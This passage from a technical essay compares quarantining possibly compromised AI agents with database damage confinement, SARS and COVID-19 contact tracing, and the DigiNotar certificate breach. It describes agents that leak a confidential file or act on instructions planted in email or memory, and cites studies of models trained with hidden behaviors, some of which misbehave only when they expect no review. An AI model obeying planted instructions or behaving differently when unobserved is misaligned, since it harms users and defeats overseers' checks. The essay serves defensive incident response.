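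A database can also take a middle course between confining everything suspicious and waiting for proof. Liu and Jajodia suggest dividing the time since the attack into periods and using past attacks to estimate how likely the data from each period is to be damaged. If 6 of 10 past attacks reached a period and those 6 damaged an average of 20% of its data, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The database then confines only data from periods whose estimates are above a chosen threshold. At the one-in-ten threshold from the earlier worked example, it would confine the data from this period. Data left unconfined can still spread damage, so the investigation has to cover new transactions too.

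### Being downstream and depending on the source

All of these systems treat a transaction as affected if it read a damaged item, even if the item made no difference to the result. Data provenance theory supports a more exact test for many database queries, which checks whether the result would still hold without the damaged input.

Buneman, Khanna and Tan, in *Why and Where* (2001), distinguished two kinds of provenance. Where-provenance identifies where a query copied a value from. Why-provenance identifies the combinations of source records, called witnesses, that are each enough to produce a result on their own.

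Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen turned this idea into algebra in *Provenance Semirings* (2007). They label each source record with a letter, multiply the letters of records that a query uses together, and add the expressions for alternative ways to reach the same result. A semiring is a set of values with addition and multiplication that follow most of the familiar rules, though subtraction may be impossible. Adding zero changes nothing, and multiplying by zero gives zero. To see the effect of deleting a record, one replaces its letter with zero.

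For example, suppose a company pays a supplier if the supplier appears in a register (record a) and has passed an inspection (record b), or if a director has approved it personally (record c). If all three records exist, the provenance of the supplier's place on the payment list is

a·b + c.

Now suppose an attacker forged record a. Setting a to zero gives

0·b + c = c.

The supplier stays on the list because c alone is enough to keep it there. In terms of why-provenance, the witnesses are {a, b} and {c}, and only {a, b} is gone.

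A result with provenance a·b + a·c also draws on all three records and has two derivations, but both need a. Setting a to zero gives zero, so no derivation remains. A simple taint mark would not distinguish this result from the earlier one, since both are downstream of a. The mark would show only that the bad record could have mattered, and the algebra is needed to determine whether it did.

The answer also depends on what counts as the result. If each letter stands for one copy of a record, a·b + c equals 2 before the forged record is removed and 1 afterward. The supplier stays on the list, but a report that counts the grounds for payment would change. If the director's approval is also forged, a and c must both be set to zero, which removes the supplier from the list.

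This form of the algebra covers queries that select, combine and merge records, but not queries that look for something missing, such as all customers who are not on a list of frozen accounts. Deleting a record can make a new result appear in such a query, which is why a trace of reads misses the damage that Xie and colleagues describe.

### Rerunning an agent without the suspect input

A language model's output has no such expression. Each derivation of a query result either uses a given record or does not, whereas a language model computes each word from all the text in front of it, mixing the contributions together through many layers of arithmetic. There is no separate term, like the c above, that excludes a suspect document. In principle, someone could write out the calculation as an enormous formula, but it would not list alternative reasons that were each sufficient for the output.

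A document also has no obvious equivalent of zero. An investigator could delete it, replace it with a blank page or substitute a harmless document of the same length. These are different inputs, so they may lead to different outputs.

The closest substitute is to run the agent again without the suspect input. The investigator restores the agent to its state just before it read the input, which removes anything it wrote under the input's influence, and lets it continue from there. Because models usually choose their words partly at random, one rerun is weak evidence. Suppose an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger in 9 of 10 reruns that include a suspect email and in none of 10 that leave it out. The email is then very probably causing the behavior, although zero out of 10 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. If the agent sends the file just as often without the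 email, the email is not necessary for that action.

That second result does not clear the email or the agent. If two documents contain the same malicious instruction, removing either one may change nothing because the other is enough, so testing them separately would make both look harmless. Removing every suspect input at once avoids this, but it may leave the agent with too little information to do anything. Harmless behavior would then be weak evidence, as it was in deepseek-v4-flash's runs on shortened records.

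A change in behavior can also mislead. The suspect document may contain legitimate facts the agent needed, so the agent may act differently because it lost them. If the investigator can identify the malicious text, removing only that text from a copy of the document gives a better comparison.

Reruns also have trouble reproducing the outside world. Web pages change, and repeating an action such as a payment could do new harm. The investigator can supply recorded answers from the original run, but only while the agent makes the same requests. Systems that repair an intrusion by re-executing selected steps have the same problem.

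Finally, a rerun tests only particular actions over a limited period. An agent that behaves the same with and without a document may still pass on the document's contents or act on them later, as some agents did in Wang's experiments.

Operators can still take an order of work for agents from multiphase confinement. In the earlier example of agents A to D, an operator could first put a reversible hold on every agent that has been active since A read the poisoned page. The operator could release almost at once any agents whose permissions gave them no contact with A, its descendants or the shared folder. The logs would then show that A spawned B before reading the page, so the operator could clear B. *Airlock* applies this kind of tracing to agents while they run. Only A, C and D would still need reruns, which are slow and uncertain. If D did the same thing when rerun without C's note, the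 operator would have some reason to release it, preferably with a check on its output and without the note in its memory.

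## How far contacts were quarantined during SARS and COVID-19

Health officials tracing an epidemic have no transaction log, so they find out who met whom mostly by asking patients. They also cannot rerun a meeting to see whether it spread the disease. In public health, "quarantine" means separating people who have been exposed but are not ill, while "isolation" is for people who are sick. Officials have to decide how close a contact must be to count, and how many steps from a patient to extend quarantine. They faced both decisions during the epidemics of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2003 and COVID-19.

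### Who fell ill in quarantine

Beijing quarantined 30,173 people during the SARS epidemic, as Ou, Dun and colleagues reported in *Efficiency of the quarantine system during the epidemic* (2003). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a survey of some of them, *Efficiency of Quarantine During an Epidemic of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, in which 2.3% of the 1,010 people analyzed developed probable SARS.

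Everyone who fell ill had been in contact with a SARS patient. Nobody fell ill among the people whose only link was to a patient's contact or to someone who merely had a fever. Officers had quarantined these people by mistake early in the outbreak, before they knew the procedures. Nor did anyone fall ill who had met a patient only before the patient had symptoms. According to the survey, it would have been enough to quarantine only people who had been in contact with an actively ill patient, at home or in hospital. This would have reduced the number in quarantine by about 66%. If it still caught every case, about one in 15 of the people quarantined would have been infected.

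The survey alone is weak evidence for releasing people who met a patient before the illness began. No cases occurred in that group, but the true risk could still have been as high as 2.8%, above the average for everyone in quarantine. A better reason to release them is that fever reliably marks when a SARS patient becomes infectious. Officials can therefore let these contacts move about, check their temperature every day and isolate them at the first sign of fever. Beijing learned this gradually. It first quarantined people who had met a patient up to 14 days before the patient's symptoms began, then reduced this to 10 days and later to 3.

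The precautions against SARS exposed some people to it. Doctors mistakenly suspected that they had SARS and sent them to hospital, where they met real patients and then needed quarantine. An operator who moved all suspect agents into one shared environment could similarly expose uncompromised agents to compromised ones.

Taiwan quarantined people more widely. CDC's *Use of Quarantine to Prevent Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* reports that 112 of 50,319 quarantined close contacts of patients (about 1 in 450) and 21 of 80,813 quarantined travelers from affected areas (about 1 in 3,850) were later diagnosed with suspected or probable SARS. These figures may overstate how many of them had SARS, because only 21 of the 108 patients with a throat swab tested positive for the virus.

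Under the threshold rule from the earlier example, quarantining the travelers made sense only if leaving an infected traveler free was over 3,800 times as bad as confining a healthy one for ten days. That ratio is high but not absurd, since unrecognized cases had started a large hospital outbreak in Taiwan that April. *Optimizing severe acute respiratory syndrome response strategies* (2007) uses a later total of 147,526 people and estimates that quarantining only those with known exposure to an infected person would have cut the number quarantined by about 64%.

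Quarantine has benefits and harms that the share of contacts who fall ill does not measure. *Quarantine for SARS, Taiwan* (Hsieh, King and colleagues, 2005) concluded that quarantine helped doctors find cases sooner, which indirectly prevented infections. CDC lists lost work, stigma and delays in reporting symptoms among the harms. Delayed reporting is especially harmful because it hides the cases from which tracing starts. *SARS Control and Psychological Effects of Quarantine, Toronto, Canada* (Hawryluck, Gold and colleagues, 2004) adds psychological and financial strain.

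Toronto officials recommended quarantine for about 30,000 people and needed only 27 enforcement orders, according to *Battling 21st-Century Scourges with a 14th-Century Toolbox* (Cetron and Simone, 2004). The most detailed figures on closeness of contact are in *Quantifying the impact of community quarantine on SARS transmission in Ontario* (Bondy, Russell and colleagues, 2009), which sorts 8,498 community contacts into four levels.

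| Level of contact | Contacts | Became SARS cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest (at least 30 minutes within one meter) | 630 | 39 | 6.2% |
| Second | 3,350 | 15 | 0.4% |
| Third | 1,555 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Most distant | 2,963 | 0 | 0% |

(The published total for the second level is 3,483, but its two parts add up to 3,350.)

The closest 7% of contacts accounted for 70% of the cases, and the closest two levels of contact accounted for all but two of the cases. Quarantining only those two levels would have spared more than half of the contacts from quarantine.

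Bondy and colleagues also estimated how much transmission quarantine prevented. Patients who were already in quarantine when their symptoms began infected an average of 0.06 other people in the community, compared with 0.20 for other patients. The difference is 0.133, or one prevented infection for every 7.5 quarantined patients. This calculation counts only people who had SARS, although the paper's abstract describes them as exposed people. Since about one contact in 150 caught the disease, officials would have had to quarantine roughly 1,100 contacts to prevent one infection in the next generation of cases. The 7.5 is itself uncertain, because Bondy and colleagues could no longer distinguish the effect from zero when they estimated the margin of error by resampling their data.

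### Contacts of contacts

None of the SARS evaluations supports tracing the contacts of contacts. COVID-19 was a harder case because people could pass on the virus before they had symptoms, or without ever developing them. By the time officials reached a patient's contacts, those contacts might already have infected others.

A 2020 simulation tested the second step on a real contact network. Residents of Haslemere, a town in southern England, had installed a phone app that tracked their positions for a BBC documentary about pandemics. Three days of data gave a network of 468 people and 1,257 links, with a link joining any two people who had spent at least five minutes within four meters of each other. Each simulated outbreak started from one infected person.

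| Measures | Median share infected after 70 days | Range of most runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 72–77% |
| Isolating people with symptoms | 66% | 62–69% |
| Also quarantining their contacts | 48% | 42–54% |
| Also quarantining contacts of contacts | 16% | 11–22% |

The second step kept about 150 of the 468 people from being infected, but it had 43% of the population in quarantine at the peak of the outbreak. In the tenth week, 26% were still in quarantine. The researchers compared this to a local lockdown.

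When people in quarantine were tested extensively and released if they tested negative, 52% of the population became infected under two-step tracing, instead of 16%. Outbreaks grew even if the tests caught every infection, because people who left quarantine healthy could catch the virus afterward. Likewise, an agent released from quarantine could be compromised later if the system still contains the poisoned document.

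Reducing contact worked better. When the researchers removed links between people who had met on only one of the three days, two-step tracing quarantined as little as 6% of the population at the peak. The number of people in quarantine also depended on how the links were arranged. It varied widely across shuffled networks with the same number of people and links, even though outbreaks were mostly of similar size, so the 43% figure is a poor guide to other networks.

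A later study, *Capturing COVID-19 spread and interplay with multi-hop contact tracing intervention* (Kim, Saeedi Bidokhti and Sarkar, 2023), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It modeled a year of infection among 672 students in Copenhagen whose phones had recorded who was near whom. At best, one-step tracing reduced infections to 41% of the level without tracing, and two-step tracing reduced them to 4%. Two-step tracing also put fewer people in quarantine than one-step tracing under almost all the conditions tested.

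The difference comes mainly from how the two models treated the people they traced. In the Haslemere simulation, everyone traced was quarantined unless a test released them. In Kim and colleagues' model, everyone traced was tested, and only those who tested positive were quarantined. The tests were assumed to be perfect except during a short period after infection when the virus is not yet detectable. No uninfected person could therefore be quarantined, and the number of quarantines fell whenever the number of detected infections did.

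Two-step tracing shifted the burden from quarantine to testing, since it always needed more tests than one-step tracing. The extra tests were well targeted, because two-step tracing still led to smaller outbreaks when Kim and colleagues added random tests to one-step tracing to make the totals equal. When people who had tested negative could not be tested again for two weeks on average, unless they developed symptoms, two-step tracing needed fewer than 27 tests a day and reduced the outbreak by up to 73% compared with one-step tracing. Trials of daily testing had already tried testing real contacts instead of quarantining them.

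A second step of tracing had worse results in studies where everyone traced was quarantined. *Effect of manual and digital contact tracing on COVID-19 outbreaks* (Barrat, Cattuto and colleagues, 2021) simulated a second step among office workers who had worn proximity sensors. The second step made outbreaks smaller, but for the same reduction it needed more quarantines than one-step tracing, and a larger share of them were false. *Digital proximity tracing on empirical contact networks for pandemic control* (Cencetti, Santin and colleagues, 2021), which used records from the same Copenhagen project as Kim and colleagues, found that a second step led to mass quarantine with no clear benefit. A second step is thus much easier to justify when traced contacts are quarantined only after a reliable test comes back positive.

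### When more tracing means fewer quarantines

In simulations by Barrat and colleagues, total quarantines at first rose with tracing effort. Among students, the total then fell, because thorough tracing ended outbreaks early and left few patients whose contacts needed quarantine.

A short calculation explains the shape of the curve. Let t be the chance that a contact of an infected person goes into quarantine, k the average number of contacts per infected person, and I the number of people who become infected over the whole outbreak. The total number of quarantines is then

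Q = t × k × I.

Tracing also reduces I. If it shrinks the outbreak by a fraction r from its original size I₀, then I = (1 − r)I₀. In the simulations, r grew roughly in proportion to t, so t can be replaced by r times a constant. This gives

Q ∝ r(1 − r).

The expression is zero when r is 0, because nobody traces anyone, and when r is 1, because there is no outbreak. It is highest when r is one half. Tracing that prevents 20% of infections therefore needs as many quarantines as tracing that prevents 80%, since 0.2 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.2. An operator who does little to trace a compromise could stop as many agents as one who traces it thoroughly, and still suffer most of the damage.

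The fall occurs only if tracing can reach enough of the contacts that matter. Among the office workers, only 6% of the people someone met were near them for the 15 minutes needed to be traceable, and tracing worked less well than among the students. The curve also doesn't show the share of quarantined people who were healthy, which rose slightly as outbreaks shrank.

### Missing contacts and late tracing

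How many contacts tracing reaches depends on how officials find them. Barrat and colleagues found that the benefit of interviews grew in proportion to the share of contacts that patients remembered. The benefit of a phone app grew with the square of the share of people who used it, because both people in an encounter need the app. If 40% of people have it, and users are spread evenly through the population, the app can record only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of encounters. The study found no minimum level of adoption below which the app was useless.

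Cencetti and colleagues compared five definitions of a risky contact, from narrow to broad, by how many healthy people each put in quarantine and how many infected people it left out. They simulated an epidemic with 40% app adoption, in which each infected person would otherwise infect 1.5 others and 80% of detectable cases were isolated. The narrowest definition left out too many infected people to contain the epidemic. The other four all contained it and left out similar numbers of infected people, but each broader definition quarantined more healthy people. The best balance came from counting only contacts longer than about 15 to 20 minutes and closer than two to three meters.

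In a faster epidemic, where each infected person would otherwise infect two others, practically none of the five definitions could contain the spread, even at 60% adoption.

*Efficacy and effectiveness of case isolation and quarantine during a growing phase* (Auranen, Shubin and colleagues, 2023) analyzed Helsinki's COVID-19 cases from July to November 2020. Of 24,069 residents in quarantine, 5.9% turned out to have the virus. The true share was probably higher, because the guidelines recommended tests only for people with symptoms. Only a third of the 4,622 cases in the study had gone into quarantine as contacts, and officials never found the source of infection for another third.

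Auranen and colleagues estimated that it took 20 quarantines to prevent one infection in the next generation. Unlike the 7.5 in Ontario, this figure counts quarantined people who did not have the virus. Those who did have it entered quarantine an average of 0.8 days before symptoms, which prevented about half of the infections they would have caused. Patients whom tracing had missed isolated themselves an average of 2.6 days after their symptoms began, which prevented about a quarter.

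Timing can matter more than coverage. Cencetti and colleagues normally assumed a two-day delay between detecting a case and isolating the patient. When the delay was three days, all five definitions failed at 40% adoption, even when every detected patient was isolated. Quarantines, false positives and false negatives all increased, because the virus had time to infect more people, who had more contacts.

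James, Plank and colleagues (2021), in *Successful contact tracing systems for COVID-19 rely on effective quarantine and isolation*, fitted a model to cases in New Zealand and found that tracing did little if it took more than about five days on average after a positive test, whatever share of contacts it reached. By then, most infected contacts had developed symptoms, taken a test and isolated themselves, and they had already caused the infections that quarantine could have prevented. James and colleagues therefore recommend quickly tracing the contacts who are easiest to find before looking for the rest.

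Quarantine and isolation worked substantially better when they stopped all transmission from half of the contacts than when they stopped half of the transmission from every contact. People leave quarantine for ordinary reasons such as buying food, keeping a job or living in crowded housing.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

The software that runs agents can record their messages and file accesses exactly, so tracing contacts doesn't have to rely on memory. But agent logs can have the same weakness as the phone app, because tracing a contact may require records from both sides. If agent C's software does not log what it writes to a shared folder, agent D's log shows that D read a note but not where the note came from. If 60% of agents keep full logs, and logging is unrelated to which agents share data, both sides of a contact are logged only 36% of the time. Routes that nobody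 thought to log, such as the shared container networks that Wu and colleagues found, would leave operators with unexplained cases like those in Helsinki.

A pause usually burdens an agent's owner much less than two weeks of confinement burdens a person, and a properly paused agent cannot break quarantine. By the threshold rule, this justifies a wider quarantine for agents than for people. An operator can also copy an exposed agent and test the copy while the original stays paused.

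Someone who is still healthy ten days after exposure to SARS can leave quarantine, but waiting does not clear an agent. A malicious instruction in an agent's memory has no incubation period and may have no effect until a certain task comes up. A paused agent is just as suspect after two weeks as on the first day, so the operator needs to test or repair it before releasing it. Late tracing is also more useful for agents than in the New Zealand model. Infected people recover, and many notice symptoms and isolate themselves, whereas a compromised agent may go on doing harm until someone finds it.

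Infection rates in people can't be used to estimate rates in agents. About 6% of the closest contacts in Ontario caught SARS, while the lowest adoption rate in RogueHandoff-20 was 40%. Agents that run on the same model are also likely to share its weaknesses, so one compromised agent is a stronger reason to suspect the others than one sick worker is to suspect their colleagues.

Ontario's method of ranking contacts could still be useful for AI agents. A subagent that received its parent's whole memory resembles one of the closest contacts, and an agent that read a one-line status message resembles a distant one, even if both are one step from the source. An operator could set the quarantine boundary by type of contact instead of number of steps, but would first need to measure the adoption rate for each type.

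Speed is the most serious difference between disease and compromised agents. In the Helsinki data, people developed symptoms an average of 3.9 days after the person who infected them, so officials had a few days to act. Agents can pass on a compromise in seconds. If each handover takes ten seconds, a compromise can spread up to 30 handovers further during a five-minute investigation. The five-day limit in James and colleagues' model reflects how quickly COVID-19 spreads and causes symptoms, and the equivalent for agents could be under a minute. People tracing one contact at a time could not keep up. An operator would have to block first and investigate afterward, as in multiphase database confinement, or have software trace contacts while the agents run.

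## Testing contacts in place of quarantining them

Most people quarantined in these epidemics were healthy, so officials could have released them early with a good enough test. In 2021, two trials in England let contacts of COVID-19 patients skip quarantine as long as they tested negative on a rapid test each day.

Young, Eyre and colleagues (2021), in *Daily testing for contacts of individuals with SARS-CoV-2 infection*, randomly assigned 201 secondary schools and colleges to one of two policies. In 99 of them, anyone who had been in close contact with a case at school stayed home for ten days, as national rules required. The other 102 offered these contacts a daily test for a week, and those who tested negative could attend school that day but still had to isolate after school and at weekends. Contacts who lived with someone isolating after a positive test could not take part.

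Schools with the isolation policy had 59.1 confirmed infections with symptoms per 100,000 people per week, and schools with the testing policy had 61.8. After adjustment for local infection rates and type of school, the rate under testing was 0.96 times the rate under isolation (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.22). The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that testing would not increase infections by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 50%. The upper end of the confidence interval was a 22% increase, so testing met that standard.

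That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the trial counted infections among all students and staff, while the contacts who could have avoided isolation through testing accounted for only 0.68% of school days. Even a large increase in transmission from so few people might barely change a whole school's infection rate. Only 42% of eligible contacts took part, and an estimate for full participation could not rule out an increase in infections of up to 34%.

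The benefit was also uncertain. Young and colleagues report that students and staff missed 1.34% of school days for COVID-related reasons under testing and 1.62% under isolation. The adjusted reduction was 20%, but the data were compatible with anything from a 46% reduction to a 19% increase.

The tests found 32 of 60 infections, a sensitivity of 53%, and wrongly flagged only 2 of 3,166 uninfected people. The infected people they missed tended to carry less virus and were probably less infectious. Only about 2% of school contacts were infected, so few infected people attended class even though the tests missed nearly half of infections.

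*Daily use of lateral flow devices by contacts of confirmed COVID-19 cases* (Love, Ready and colleagues, 2022) measured onward transmission more directly. The trial assigned 54,923 adult contacts to either ten days of isolation or seven daily tests, with each negative result lifting isolation for 24 hours. It then followed the close contacts of participants who became infected. In the testing group, 6.3% of those contacts became cases, compared with 7.5% in the isolation group. The trial's non-inferiority margin allowed the rate in the testing group to be up to 1.9 percentage points higher, and it was 1.2 points lower. One possible reason is that people who tested daily learned sooner that they were infected, since the isolation group took only one test.

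### Why a simulation favored quarantine

*Comparison of contact tracing methods* (Tan, Kurupatham and colleagues, 2025) reached a very different result by simulating COVID-19 in 10,000 networks based on Singapore's contact-tracing records. Without any measures, each case infected an average of 2.66 other people. The table shows how much tracing reduced that number when officials tested contacts and when they quarantined them.

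| Infections detected without tracing | Contacts traced | Reduction with testing | Reduction with quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Last 2 days | 12% | 46% |
| 25% | Last 16 days | 14% | 50% |
| 25% | Last 2 days, plus clusters | 22% | 62% |
| 75% | Last 2 days | 20% | 72% |
| 75% | Last 16 days | 21% | 74% |
| 75% | Last 2 days, plus clusters | 26% | 73% |

Quarantine reduced transmission by 34 to 53 percentage points more than testing did. When officials detected 75% of infections, quarantine brought the average number of people each case infected below one and ended outbreaks, while testing left it at about two. With two-day tracing and high detection, health authorities spent $330 per infection prevented under quarantine, compared with $1,873 under testing, because quarantine ended outbreaks before many people needed tracing. These figures exclude the burden on the people quarantined.

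The simulation differs from the trials mainly in how well quarantine worked. In the simulation, quarantine was mandatory, began the day officials identified a contact and caught every infected contact. English schools could keep contacts out of class but could not control what they did elsewhere. *Feasibility and acceptability of daily testing at school*, an interview study of the same policy, cites evidence that as few as 11% of contacts without symptoms may have followed the isolation rules outside school. The trials therefore compared testing with quarantine as people actually practiced it.

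Another difference is that tested contacts in the simulation went on mixing normally, whereas those in the school trial tested daily and were supposed to isolate outside school hours. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that real contacts might become more careful after a warning, which would make testing more effective than in their model.

*Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a 2025 review, rated the certainty of the evidence on daily testing as moderate. Both trials in the review supported daily testing, but one of the modeling studies concluded that it could not contain outbreaks.

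Since a paused agent cannot break quarantine, the trials are weak support for letting exposed agents keep working between tests.

### How the NHS app narrowed its quarantine

Counting fewer people as contacts also reduces false quarantine. The NHS COVID-19 app, used in England and Wales, alerted people whose phones had been within about two meters of an infected user's phone for at least 15 minutes. It advised them to isolate for up to ten days. In the week to July 21, 2021, it sent a record 689,313 alerts, according to the BBC's *NHS Covid-19 app pings rise by over 70,000 to new record*. Businesses complained of staff shortages, and the government let some key workers take daily tests instead of isolating.

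On August 2, the government changed the app to alert contacts from the previous two days, instead of five, when a user without symptoms tested positive. The UK government's *NHS COVID-19 app updated to notify fewer contacts to isolate* explains that this would spare contacts who had met the user when the user was unlikely to be at peak infectiousness.

Leng, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of notification window length*, estimated that if everyone used the app and followed its advice, a five-day period would reduce transmission by 52% and a two-day period by 32%. The two-day period would reduce transmission more only if the five-day period deterred more than four in ten of the people who would otherwise have used the app and followed its advice.

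Some people did stop using the app. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, found that the number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell by 24%, from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in late September. That is less than four in ten, but it does not count people who kept the app and ignored its alerts, so it is unclear whether the shorter period prevented more infections than it allowed.

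Better evidence on where to set the threshold came in 2023, when Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues compared the exposures the app had measured with the positive tests users later reported (*Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*). For short exposures, the chance of a reported infection rose by 1.1 percentage points per hour. Half of all contacts lasted less than about 40 minutes, but 82% of transmissions came from contacts lasting more than an hour. A one-hour threshold would therefore have spared more than half the contacts while keeping over 80% of the benefit of tracing. By comparison, the two-day look-back kept about 60% of the five-day period's effect in Leng and colleagues' model (32% divided by 52%).

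These infection rates understate the true rates, because many infected people did not report a test through the app. The analysis also covers only contacts risky enough to trigger an alert. But it suggests that using measured exposure to decide whom to quarantine can reduce the number of people quarantined while missing fairly few infections. Ferretti and colleagues also considered a combined policy, in which people with intermediate exposure take a test instead of quarantining. In an illustrative calculation, this policy reduced social and economic costs by 30% to 50% with a similar effect on the epidemic.

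### What a negative test is worth

Whether a negative test justifies release depends on how likely the person or agent was to be infected beforehand. Let p be that probability and s the test's sensitivity, the share of infected or compromised subjects that it detects. Assume for now that the test never flags a clean one. A tested agent then passes in one of two ways:

- It is compromised and the test misses it, with probability p(1 − s).
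- It is clean, with probability 1 − p.

The chance that an agent that has passed is compromised is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

remaining risk = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 1 − p].

Suppose 50 of 100 quarantined agents are compromised. A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 finds 45 of them, so 5 compromised agents pass, as do the 50 clean ones. The remaining risk is 5/55, or about 9%. With a sensitivity of 0.8, 10 compromised agents pass, and the remaining risk is 10/60, or about 17%. If the operator's threshold is 10%, as in the earlier worked example, the operator can release agents that pass the first test but not those that pass the second.

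Rearranging the formula gives the sensitivity needed to reach a threshold T:

s ≥ 1 − [T/(1 − T)] × [(1 − p)/p].

| Chance of compromise before the test | Remaining risk, s = 0.8 | Remaining risk, s = 0.9 | Sensitivity needed for a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 22% |
| 25% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 9.1% | 89% |
| 80% | 44.4% | 28.6% | 97% |

A negative result from a poor test is enough to release a distant descendant, but releasing an agent that inherited its parent's whole memory may require a nearly perfect test. In the schools, a negative result left a risk of about 1% among contacts who had a 2% chance of infection. A test with the same sensitivity would leave a risk of 32% among agents with a 50% chance of compromise.

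Repeating a test helps if its misses are independent. Two such tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.8, would together miss 4% of compromised agents, which lowers the remaining risk at p = 0.5 from 17% to under 4%. Repeated tests work well for a virus partly because the amount of virus in an infected person changes from day to day. A paused agent does not change, so a test that misses a compromise for a systematic reason is likely to miss it again.

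False alarms make a negative result less reassuring, because a smaller share of the agents that pass are clean. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector of poisoned memory on harmless agents running on 13 models. The detector flagged 24.7% of runs when memory use was optional and 57.6% when it was mandatory, because it reacted to any agent that consulted its memory before sending an email. If a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 had these false alarm rates, the remaining risk at p = 0.5 would be about 12% or 19% instead of 9%, both above the 10% threshold.

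### Testing a copy of an agent

If an operator pauses an agent and tests a copy of it with simulated tools, a compromise the test misses does no harm until the operator releases the original. But the operator still needs to know the test's sensitivity, which depends heavily on the tasks the copy gets.

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, studied agents that had saved a harmful instruction in memory during an earlier session. When later asked to draft an email, three models did no harm in 40 runs each. They almost never sent anything during this task, so they had little occasion to act on the instruction. When a changed task supplied the content and asked them to send the email, they carried out the instruction in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively.

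Forty harmless runs would ordinarily suggest that the true rate of harm is below about 7%. Here they gave almost no evidence about the sending task, and more runs of the drafting task would not have helped. An operator could learn more by repeating the sending task. If a compromised copy does harm in a quarter of those runs, and the runs are independent, eight runs would expose it about 90% of the time.

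Reading the copy's memory avoids the need to guess the right task. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a general-purpose classifier perfectly separated infected lists of stored memories from clean ones on the test data. It also flagged legitimate instructions from users, but rewording its question to ask where an instruction came from largely fixed this. The test data covered only one kind of attack, so the perfect score may not hold for malicious text written to look like an ordinary office rule. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks an agent's memories by how suspicious they are, partly by estimating which ones caused harmful behavior. It is designed for use after someone has seen that behavior, so it is less suited to clearing an agent that has done nothing wrong yet.

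A harmful tendency in the model's weights leaves no text in memory to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text. Using these figures as sensitivities in the formula would give a remaining risk of 39% and 30%, respectively, at p = 0.5.

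This test is only roughly comparable to an incident. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator did not know what to look for, while an operator who has already caught one compromised agent often does. But the investigator was allowed ten guesses, which is generous, and every model had a hidden behavior, so the results don't show how often the investigator would raise a false alarm.

Investigators who know what behavior to look for can use a different kind of test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers. Ten prompting methods meant to expose such behavior could not distinguish these models from clean ones. The researchers then briefly trained both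 the altered and clean models on blatant examples of the behavior, allowing only 5% of each model's parameters to change. The models that already had the hidden behavior picked it up faster than the clean ones.

This test changes the model, so it has to run on a copy. It also needs a comparison with a similar model known to be clean or with unrelated behaviors taught to the same model. Kane and colleagues did not compare the test with other methods in a realistic audit. A difference in learning speed also cannot be used directly as the sensitivity in the release formula.

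An operator who has found the malicious text could measure the proposed test's sensitivity directly by planting the text in copies of known-clean agents and testing them. Suppose agents have a 50% chance of being compromised, and the operator will release them only if a negative test lowers that chance to 10% or less. The test can then miss at most one compromised agent in nine. Twenty-six detections in a row would show this with 95% confidence. The result would apply only to agents with similar models, tools and tasks, and only if the attacker had not reworded the text as it spread.

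## Revoking certificates and agent credentials from a breached issuer

Testing agents one at a time works only if the operator can list them all. Companies that vouch for websites have had to revoke bad certificates both with and without a complete list of them.

When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs this file after checking that the applicant controls the name. The authority's root certificate usually signs a few intermediate certificates, which sign the certificates of individual websites. The authority can revoke a single certificate by its serial number, and a browser maker can reject every certificate descended from a root by no longer trusting that root.

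### DigiNotar's missing records

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that issued certificates for ordinary websites and for government services. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the breach, reported in *Black Tulip* (2012) that an intruder broke into DigiNotar's network on June 17, 2011, and issued the first fraudulent certificate on July 10. A routine check exposed the fraud on July 19. Over the next eight days, DigiNotar revoked the fraudulent certificates it found, and its staff believed they had contained the breach.

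They had missed a certificate for google.com. In August, an attacker used it to intercept traffic meant for Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The attack came to light on August 28, when a Gmail user posted a warning that the Chrome browser had displayed.

Fox-IT eventually found evidence of 531 fraudulent certificates in the logs and obtained copies of 333. For the other 198 it had only log entries, which gave the name on each certificate but not the serial number that DigiNotar needed to revoke it. The servers' databases also contained 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Fox-IT thought it plausible that most or all of these came from fraudulent certificates, though software errors could have produced some.

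Nobody could turn these counts into a complete list of fraudulent certificates. DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and someone had deleted or altered database records. On the server that issued government certificates, logging had stopped for eight hours on July 2. A server with a clean log could therefore still have issued fraudulent certificates.

On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar began telling browsers that any serial number missing from its records was revoked. This blocked unlisted certificates without anyone having to find them. But Fox-IT could not rule out that the intruder had made forgeries with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine certificates, which would have passed the check. Industry standards therefore called for revoking everything the affected authorities had issued.

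Fox-IT made one exception, for certificates used in retail payments. The intruder had broken into the server that issued them too, but signing a certificate also required a smartcard, and DigiNotar said the card had been in a vault the whole time. DigiNotar had no such account of its other cards. The logs on another server, Taxi-CA, also showed nothing unusual, but Fox-IT could not clear it because it had 24 unexplained serial numbers and there was no record of the cards.

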